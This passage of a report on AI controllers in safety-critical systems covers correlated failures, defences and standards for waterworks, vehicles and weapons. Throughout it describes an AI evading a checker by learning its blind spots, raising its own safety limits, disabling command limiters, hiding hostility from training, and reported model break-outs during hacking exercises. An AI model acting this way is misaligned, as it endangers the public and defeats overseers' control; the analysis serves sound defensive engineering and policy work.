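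An AI that knows the checker's blind spots has the same advantage. Without that knowledge, an AI has to guess, and each wrong guess leaves a blocked command in the log. If operators disconnect the AI after three blocked commands, random guessing succeeds about 0.3% of the time. Counting blocked commands as well as blocking them therefore adds protection for little extra effort, but it does not help against an AI that has read the checker's code and needs only one attempt.

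### How often equipment fails together

Safety engineers call the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause the beta factor. For oil and gas safety equipment, a standard data handbook gave values of 5% to 7%. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations and recommended higher values, from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. If the shared fraction in the example were 12%, the report's value for shutdown valves, the checker would let an unsafe command through about once a year.

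These figures describe groups of similar devices, so they do not directly apply to an AI and its checker, but the same kinds of cause are relevant. At one installation, some emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. The same hydraulic unit powered them all, and air had probably remained in its lines after an overhaul. At a waterworks, the AI and its checker might share a power supply, a network switch or a technician who calibrates both sensors wrongly.

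Buying different equipment removes some of these shared causes, but it can add others. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians at a plant with many kinds of device have less practice with each, and may make more mistakes.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A second copy of a program does not protect against mistakes in the code, because both copies contain them. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own programs from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The system then follows the output that the majority of the programs produce.

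*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

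The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, about 127 inputs would have caused multiple programs to fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Rounding can make the two comparisons give different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected with the help of an earlier experiment. A common teacher is also an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

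A better explanation may be that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs, written by programmers who never spoke to each other, each fail on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one in 1,000 inputs on average, and multiplying these rates gives a predicted joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if the programs fail independently of each other among the hard inputs, both fail on 1% of those inputs, or one in 10,000 of all inputs, which is a hundred times the predicted rate.

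The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that users of N-version programming cannot assume the versions fail independently, not that the technique is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for extremely reliable software either. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years, to confirm a combined failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence.

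*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The study attempted 69 programs using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

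Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three on 131. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removes an error only when no more than one of the three programs makes it.

### AI models that share errors

A plant that uses one AI model to check another faces the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

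Upgrading both the controller and the checker may therefore help less than the engineers expect. Suppose the AI in the first example becomes ten times more accurate, but the shared fraction of its errors rises from 5% to 20%. Dangerous commands then get through at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, an improvement by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. If all the forecasters make errors of similar size, averaging the three models reduces the typical error by about 8%, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by about 32%.

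These results show that buying from two companies does not guarantee independence, although they come from exam questions and forecasts, not control commands, and so cannot predict how often two models would misjudge a chlorine dose together. To find a better guide to independence, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the writing of 38 models in pairs, since two texts with common patterns compress well together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The measure was only a modest predictor, so engineers should also compare the two models' errors directly, on the plant's own difficult days.

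Differences between models give less protection against an adversary. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), inputs designed to fool one model can also fool others with a similar structure. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that a common tool interface or misleading context can compromise several models at once. A chlorine sensor wired to a simple alarm is often a better check on an AI than a second AI, because the sensor and alarm have little in common with the AI they check.

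### Eight defences compared

| Defence | Misjudgment | Manipulation | Active attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models | Help, because they make fewer errors in conditions like those in their training | Help a little, but an attacker can look for the errors that remain | Little help, because greater ability does not remove a reason to attack and may make an attack easier |
| Alignment training | Helps if the AI learns to report doubt, but cannot correct a false reading | Helps the AI refuse harmful instructions, but not recognise a well-faked flood | Helps if it prevents the attack, but good behaviour in tests cannot confirm this |
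| Redundancy | Catches errors that the duplicates do not share | Forces the attacker to deceive several parts, unless one trick works on all | Weak if the duplicates are AI models with the same tendencies |
| Authentication | No help, because a mistaken order carries a valid code | Stops forged commands, but not false readings or injected text | Stops the AI posing as an engineer, unless it finds the engineer's key |
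| Human approval | Catches errors that a person can see in time | Works if the person has readings that the intruder cannot change | Works if the person does not rely on the AI's own account |
| Emergency stop | Limits the harm if a safe state exists | Limits the harm, but the attacker may trigger it | Works only if the AI cannot disable it or hide the danger |
| External rules, including runtime assurance | Block forbidden commands if the readings are true | Block them too, but false readings can mislead the rules | Hold if the AI cannot change them, but permitted commands can still do harm |
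| Physical limits | Cap the harm whatever the AI orders | Cap it against any remote attacker | Cap it unless the AI persuades someone to alter the equipment |

Physical limits work well against all three threats because they don't depend on readings, passwords or judgment about the AI. But they usually prevent only extremes. For example, a pump too small to add too much chlorine can still easily add too little.

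### Two views of alignment training

Wang and colleagues are much more critical of several of these defences. In their own comparison table, they rate better models, alignment and human intervention as partial solutions to misjudgment and no solution to manipulation or active attack, while they rate Governable AI as a full solution to all three. In the text, however, they accept that alignment reduces some cases of manipulation.

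By contrast, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind make alignment the first line of defence against a hostile AI. Shah and Flynn (2026) write in *Securing the future of AI agents* that the company kept this approach in its plan for its own AI agents.

Wang and colleagues ask what would stop an AI that already seeks catastrophe. Alignment training cannot score well on that question, because the training has already failed on a hostile AI. DeepMind also wants to make a hostile AI less likely to arise.

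Suppose that 1% of models would become hostile without alignment training, and 0.1% with it. If the other safeguards stop nine hostile models in ten, training lowers the chance of a successful attack from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If a model is already hostile, the chance is still one in ten, and Wang and colleagues are concerned with this last figure.

This calculation also multiplies rates, so it has the same weakness as the earlier one. The models that remain hostile after training may be those that hide their hostility best. If the safeguards stop only half of them, the chance of a successful attack is one in 2,000. In that case, training only halves the risk.

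DeepMind's order of defences makes sense for a company that trains its own models. A waterworks usually buys a model and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. The training is still useful, but the waterworks should design its other safeguards as if the training had failed. Operators should also be cautious about Wang and colleagues' perfect scores for Governable AI, because they depend on adequate rules and accurate readings.

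### How an emergency stop can help an attacker

An emergency stop immediately halts a system or cuts the AI off from it. It also gives outsiders a new target, because triggering a stop may be much easier than taking control. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. This keeps trains apart when one program fails, but an intruder who can alter either program can stop the traffic.

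Requiring more evidence before stopping makes false stops rarer but missed dangers more likely. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, independently of the others.

| The system stops if | Missed dangers | False stops | To force a stop, an attacker must fake | To prevent a stop, an attacker must blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports danger | 0.01% | 2% | One sensor | Both sensors |
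| Both of two sensors report danger | 2% | 0.01% | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Two of three sensors report danger | 0.03% | 0.03% | Two sensors | Two sensors |

Two out of three is often a good compromise, but the percentages hold only if the sensors fail independently. An attacker who controls the network that all three use can force or prevent a stop under any of these rules.

Designers can also reduce what an attacker gains from a false stop. At the example waterworks, the stop could disconnect the AI and switch to the plant's ordinary fallback, which holds a safe dose and calls an operator. A false stop on a normal day would then cause little more than extra work. A robotaxi company could use a separate stop command for each city, so that one stolen password could not halt the whole fleet.

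### Security updates and safety approval

Security engineers want to correct a flaw as soon as they learn of it, because attackers may know about it too. But any change can introduce an error, as Waymo's August 2025 release did in how its cars behaved around school buses, so safety engineers want to test the correction first. A safety certificate usually covers only the version that an assessor examined, so even a small security update may mean repeating part of the assessment.

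*Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (Tanha, Hashim and colleagues, 2012) describes this conflict in power-grid control systems. Updates could have unknown effects, and engineers lacked complete environments to test them in. Firewalls and antivirus programs could also slow the data operators needed, so operators tended to turn them off. Computers have become much faster since 2012, but people still have a reason to bypass a security measure that interferes with their work.

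The usual way to reduce the conflict is to separate the parts that need frequent updates from the parts that need certification. The waterworks could keep its chlorine limiter in a simple device with no network connection, and update the computers around it every week. If someone finds a serious flaw in a certified device that does need a connection, engineers can disconnect it from the network while they test a fix. This is practical only if the device can work offline for a while, so a robotaxi that needs a connection to operate safely would have to stay parked.

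### When human approval becomes routine

Official guidance on AI in industrial systems emphasises human decisions and failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. But human approval works poorly if people have to give it constantly. The example AI sends 1,440 dose orders a day, which would take 12 hours to check at 30 seconds each. If one order in 10,000 is unsafe, the operator will see an unsafe one only about once a week, and may well stop looking closely.

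A better arrangement is to ask for approval only when an order differs by more than, say, 10 grams a minute from the last dose that a person approved. If the rule compared each order only with the previous one, an AI or an intruder could raise the dose by 1 gram every minute, taking it from 20 grams to 90 in 70 minutes without anyone approving it.

Some systems use human review only when two AI models disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) points out that no person then sees the errors on which the models agree. In the checker example, this kind of review would leave the rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour almost unchanged, because nearly all of it comes from commands that both the AI and the checker get wrong. Reviewing a random 1% of the commands on which they agree, about 14 a day, would stop few of these errors in time but could eventually reveal that they exist.

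Shah and Flynn recommend reviewing low-risk, reversible actions afterwards and blocking the most dangerous ones before they happen. For the waterworks, this means the AI can make small dose changes immediately, but any change to a safeguard has to wait for approval from a person, who should check the water independently of the AI.

### An order of choice for the waterworks

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that the danger of an industrial AI depends on what it is authorised to change, and that a controller should never be the last protection against its own errors. Koelemij notes that process-safety engineers prefer to remove or reduce a hazard before adding devices to guard against it. This suggests the following order for the example waterworks.

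1. Fit physical limits. The AI controls an everyday pump that cannot deliver more than 50 grams of chlorine a minute. For floods, a second pump adds another 50 grams, but only an operator standing beside it can switch it on. There is then no electronic ceiling for an intruder or the AI to raise. To justify this layer, engineers should measure each pump's output at full speed and compare it with the lowest flow and chlorine demand on record. If the flow halves, 50 grams a minute becomes a dose of 10 milligrams per litre, so the everyday pump also needs a hard-wired device that slows it when the flow drops. A timer should remind the operator to switch off the flood pump.

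2. Give the AI minimal authority. It can set the dose and nothing else. The evidence should come from engineers who log in with the AI's own credentials and try everything it must not do, such as changing an alarm or opening maintenance records. Every attempt should fail, and the engineers should repeat the test after each update.

3. Measure the chlorine independently. The separately wired sensor after the dosing point should raise an alarm if the residual leaves its limits. This covers doses that are too small, which the pumps cannot prevent. Staff can test it by feeding false readings to the AI and checking that this sensor still agrees with a hand-tested sample. Maintenance records should show how often it has failed together with the AI's sensors.

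4. Prepare to run the plant without the AI. Timed drills, some without warning and some in flood conditions, should show that staff can disconnect the AI and set a safe dose before the treated water in the tanks runs out.

5. Separate the networks and authenticate commands. Outside testers should try to send the pump a false order, and the plant should invite different testers each time.

6. Add external rules on the minimum dose, the speed of changes and the total chlorine used. Exhaustive tests can show that the software applies the rules correctly. Engineers should also replay several years of plant records, including floods, to find out how often the rules would have blocked a good dose.

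7. Require human approval for rare, important changes. The plant can measure how well this works by mixing harmless but clearly wrong requests with the real ones. If staff reject all of 59 such requests, the plant can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 requests of that kind. Requests from a clever adversary may be harder to recognise.

8. Improve the AI and add AI monitors. Tests on difficult days from the plant's records can show how often the controller errs and how many of its errors a monitor shares. Good results could justify letting the AI set doses in a wider range of weather, but not giving it control of the flood pump.

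## What rules for vehicles and infrastructure require

In practice, standards and laws determine many of the defences that the engineers at the example waterworks were free to choose. A technical standard is a published method that engineers follow voluntarily, unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it. Most standards deal with one kind of threat, such as a broken part or an outside attack, so a company can comply with a standard and leave other threats unexamined.

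### Four standards for one braking failure

If a driverless car travelling through a city at 50 km/h does not brake for a pedestrian, the standard that applies depends on why it did not brake.

- A fault in the brake computer loses the command. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a car's electronics, including mistakes in their software.
- Every part works as designed, but the software mistakes a person carrying a sheet of plywood for a road sign. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm without malfunction, which engineers call a failure of the "safety of the intended functionality".
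- An outsider blocks the command. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks on vehicles.
- The recognition model made the plywood mistake because its training data included hardly anyone carrying large objects. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that contain AI.

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they look for unknown ones through testing. Waymo's cars, for example, slowed down for flooded lanes without stopping, although no part had broken. This hazard remained unknown until somebody noticed what the cars did.

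ISO 21448 covers a stray reflection that blinds a car's lidar, but it excludes cyberattacks, so a laser that somebody aims at the lidar is a matter for security engineers. If two teams analyse these cases separately, one may accept a weakness that the other would have corrected.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds detail about the model itself. In the plywood case, engineers would specify which kinds of pedestrian the training data must include, measure how often the model still misses them, and decide whether radar is needed to detect those it misses. The document is a "publicly available specification", a form that ISO uses when practice is still too unsettled for a full standard. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, which are all forms of misjudgment or malfunction.

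### Rating a hazard and rating an attack

ISO 26262 rates a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3. Exposure, from E1 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C1 to C3, measures how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same result: a sum of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

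The missed braking command might be rated S3 because a collision at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian, E4 because a city car meets pedestrians on almost every trip, and C3 because nobody is at the wheel to brake. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. If the car had a driver, and at least 90% of drivers could still stop in time, controllability would be C2 and the hazard would be ASIL C, a less strict requirement for the same brakes.

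Engineers assume in this calculation that the fault happens, so they leave out its probability. The ASIL then sets how rare they have to make the fault. For ASIL D, the target is fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

Because attackers do not strike at random, engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 rate an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry it out. One permitted way to rate feasibility is to add up points for what the attacker needs. The table below applies the example scale in the standard's annex to three invented attackers, who all block the same braking command over the car's mobile connection.

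| What the attack takes | Expert starting from nothing | Less skilled attacker with an AI tool | Anyone, after the method is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Confidential: 7 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
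| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 34 | 15 | 0 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |

The standard's example risk matrix runs from 1 to 5. With a severe impact, the three attacks score 2, 4 and 5. A manufacturer might accept a risk of 2 but would have to act on a risk of 5, even though the car and the ASIL would be the same in both cases. An attack rating can therefore go out of date suddenly, while a hazard rating usually holds until someone changes the car or its use.

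Exposure also matters much less to an attacker, who can wait for dangerous conditions. If a braking fault is dangerous only on ice, and the car spends less than 1% of its time on icy roads, exposure falls to E2 and the hazard drops from ASIL D to ASIL B.

A "very low" feasibility rating means that an attack would take a lot of effort. It does not imply a low failure rate, because nobody knows how many people are willing to make that effort.

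### Approval under the United Nations rules

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling cars in the countries that apply it. Before approving a vehicle type, an authority must certify the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risks. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must manage risks from its suppliers, monitor cars already on the road for attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. In the European Union, the regulation has covered all new cars since July 2024. It does not apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so it does not cover Waymo's American fleet.

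On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also reported the approval. The regulation is not yet in force and is still a draft, provisionally numbered 185, according to the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July. It takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

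The draft covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes a companion text for a different UN agreement, whose parties include the United States. That text calls for virtual, track and road tests, and for monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

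A safety case suits AI better than a fixed list of tests, because the manufacturer must explain why its evidence applies to the roads where the car will drive. It also depends heavily on the assessor's judgment. The 100 million miles Waymo's cars drove before August 2025 would have looked impressive in a safety case, but the next software release introduced the school-bus error. The monitoring requirement is therefore at least as important as the initial approval.

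### Safety and security in industrial plants

For industrial equipment, the basic functional safety standard is IEC 61508. IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants, such as refineries and chemical works. Both use Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), from 1 to 4, which state how reliably a protective device must work. For a device that the plant needs no more than once a year, the levels are:

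| Level | Permitted chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the AI at the waterworks orders an excessive dose once every two years, and an overdose is acceptable at most once in 1,000 years. The limiter may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2.

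IEC 61511 also bars engineers from assuming that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless that system itself meets the standard. This rule long predates today's AI, but it suits AI controllers very well. Even if a supplier advertises "zero human error" and a spotless record, engineers must design the limiter for a controller that fails dangerously at least once every 11 years.

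The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers machine learning. Its tables of software techniques advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes several ways to combine AI with safety functions. One is to let the AI run the equipment while a conventional safety function without AI keeps it safe. The example plant uses this arrangement, which is much easier to certify than a learned model.

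A SIL applies to failures, so the limiter's rating means little once an intruder has raised its limit. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 therefore requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, and IEC 62443 provides the methods for it. Engineers choose a security level for each zone of the plant based on the type of attacker the zone must withstand.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
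| 1 | Someone who breaches security casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills in industrial control and moderate motivation |
| 4 | An attacker with sophisticated means, extensive resources, skills in industrial control and high motivation |

AI makes the difference between levels 2 and 3 less meaningful, because models like those in the Booz Allen tests can supply the industrial skills that used to separate level 3 attackers from level 2 attackers. A small waterworks that chose level 2 should therefore reconsider.

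### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. It includes a table of ten risks, most of which concern misjudgment. In the version below, the last column relates each risk to the three threats.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Closest threat |
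|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Somebody manipulates the data, model or software, for example by prompt injection | Manipulation |
| Data quality | Poor sensor data produce a poor model, and a central store of plant data helps attackers plan | Misjudgment and manipulation |
| Model drift | The process changes and the model becomes less accurate | Misjudgment |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot work out why the model erred | Any, because the cause is harder to find |
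| Operator workload | False alarms distract staff or stop the plant needlessly | Misjudgment |
| Regulatory compliance | The plant cannot produce the records of AI decisions that a regulator requires | Any, for the same reason |
| Dependency on AI | Staff miss what the AI misses and forget how to run the plant by hand | Any, because the fallback gets weaker |
| Interoperability | The AI and older equipment do not exchange data properly | Misjudgment |
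| Complexity | The extra parts make faults harder to trace | Misjudgment |
| Reliability | The AI makes poor decisions or invents facts | Misjudgment |

Under reliability, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be dependable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens both reasons, but the advice remains sound because prompt injection is still a problem and testing has limits.

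It is less clear where a safety decision begins. At the waterworks, raising the limiter's ceiling is obviously one. Setting the dose is a harder case because it looks like routine control, yet too much can poison people and too little can leave germs in the water. It is probably best to judge this by the physical limits. If the pump cannot deliver a harmful amount and an independent sensor catches a dose that is too small, the AI's choice within that range is no longer a safety decision.

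The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI does change the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in. This is more realistic than having a person approve every order, but stricter than the practice at K-water's plant in Hwaseong. South Korea was not among the countries behind the guidance.

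The agencies advise pushing data out of the plant's network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. They recommend one-way transfers for data that has to reach business networks. But an AI that sets a chlorine dose still needs a way to send commands back into the plant. This difficulty doesn't arise in the guidance's worked example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, for which the worst outcome listed is replacing equipment too early.

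The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform to trigger that switch, add the steps for bypassing it to their emergency plans, and make sure operators keep their manual skills. In its own summary of the guidance, the NSA (2025) adds that plants should adopt AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, which would rule out quite a few projects if plant managers applied it strictly.

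The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly address office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certification that critical infrastructure requires.

### Errors and attacks in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Its provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, separates misjudgment from manipulation almost exactly. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, and mentions poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

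Two of the borderline cases from the waterworks fit these rules poorly. An operator who orders the AI to poison the water is neither unauthorised nor a third party, and an AI that raises the limiter's ceiling is not a third party either. A lawyer could call the AI's behaviour a fault under paragraph 4, but a backup plan offers little protection against a controller that might attack the backup. Article 14 requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system, which would help as long as the AI cannot interfere.

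These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. For stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.

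The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended only for automation or performance optimisation do not count. The dosing AI could be classified either way. Chlorine is added to water to prevent disease, so controlling the dose sounds like a safety function. But a supplier could market the same software as a way to save chemicals and staff time, and argue that the high-risk rules do not apply. The overdose would be equally harmful in both cases, so stated purpose seems the wrong basis for classifying AI that can issue commands.

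The AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law, which is supposed to adopt corresponding requirements later. Machinery has now also moved out of the full high-risk regime under the amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Until it does, manufacturers may rely on relevant standards developed for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on workplace safety.

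The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the rules for machinery. They apply from 20 January 2027; lawmakers corrected the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention in that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

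One provision of the regulation is also relevant to active attack, although it does not mention hostile AI. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A robot arm that learned to raise its own speed limit would break this requirement, whatever the reason. The same protection on a chlorine limiter would have stopped the AI in the active attack scenario from raising the chlorine limit.

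### Loss of control and the EU investigations

European rules address active attack most directly in a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models. Barrett and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources of this risk. The definition covers more than active attack, since people can also lose control by ceasing to supervise a system meaningfully, for example when an operator approves every dose order without reading it.

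The code is voluntary. Its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the underlying duty to address risks of large-scale harm is binding on companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control among these risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

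Its first test concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during hacking exercises. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that European Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July. On 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on "incidents of loss of control of models". Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

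Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has not confirmed this. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

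The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers disagree. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can reply that they never meant to test anything on real systems. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another argument against the companies, that they failed in how they assessed the risks of their internal research. This argument seems stronger, because it does not depend on whether an accidental attack on a real company was a "test". It would also give the companies a reason to contain their models properly.

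Whatever the outcome, these duties fall on the company that develops the model. If a waterworks buys the model and connects it to a pump, the code does not require the waterworks to plan for loss of control.

### Whether any standard treats the AI as an adversary

None of the technical standards for vehicles or plants described here requires engineers to assume that the controller itself may work against its safeguards.

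| Rule | Misjudgment | Manipulation | Active attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Main subject | Left to security standards | Not addressed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Left to safety standards | Main subject | Not addressed |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Main subject | Security assessment | Not addressed |
| IEC 62443 | Accidental breaches only | Main subject | Limits on what any software may do |
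| December 2025 guidance | Most of the risk table | Part of the risk table | Not in the risk table, though the advice on fallback helps |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 | Not named |
| Machinery Regulation | Covered | Covered | Limits on what a machine may learn to change |
| EU code of practice | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Covered as loss of control, for model developers only |

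Of the technical standards, IEC 62443 comes closest. It treats software processes as users, alongside people and devices, so a plant can give the AI its own account with the fewest possible permissions. CISA and its partners similarly recommend logging the AI under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. But the standard's security levels describe attackers partly by their motivation, and nobody knows how to rate that for an AI model that controls dosing.

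ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this problem because its feasibility rating leaves out motivation. Engineers could add the AI to their list of attackers and score it the same way as the others. Suppose a general-purpose model runs a car and could disable the module that limits its commands. The attack might take less than a day and require expert skill, but only documents already in the model's files and no equipment or access beyond what it has. That gives 6 points for expertise and none for anything else, so the feasibility is high. If the impact is severe, the risk is 5 out of 5, and the manufacturer has to reduce it.

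Engineers can do this without waiting for a new standard. If they moved the module to separate hardware that the model cannot write to, the score for the outsider who hijacks the model would also change.

Requiring such an analysis everywhere would burden plants that run only simple prediction models, so a sensible rule would apply only when a general-purpose model can issue commands or change settings. The machinery provision is a simpler template for legislators because it prohibits a machine from loosening its own safety limits, whatever the reason.

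## Weapons under AI control

Unlike a car or a chlorine pump, which should never hurt anyone, a weapon exists to do harm, so its safeguards have to allow the harm that a commander intends and prevent any other harm. An enemy will certainly try to deceive the weapon and may cut its communications. There may be no safe state, because holding fire can also lead to deaths.

Suppose an air-defence crew sees an object that is either a missile about to kill 20 people or a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. If p is the probability that it is a missile, holding fire results in 20p deaths on average, and firing results in 2 × (1 − p). Firing results in fewer deaths on average whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%, so a crew that followed this rule would sometimes shoot at objects that were probably friendly. The calculation assumes that the interceptor always hits. It does not apply to attacks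 on people, because the laws of war require soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

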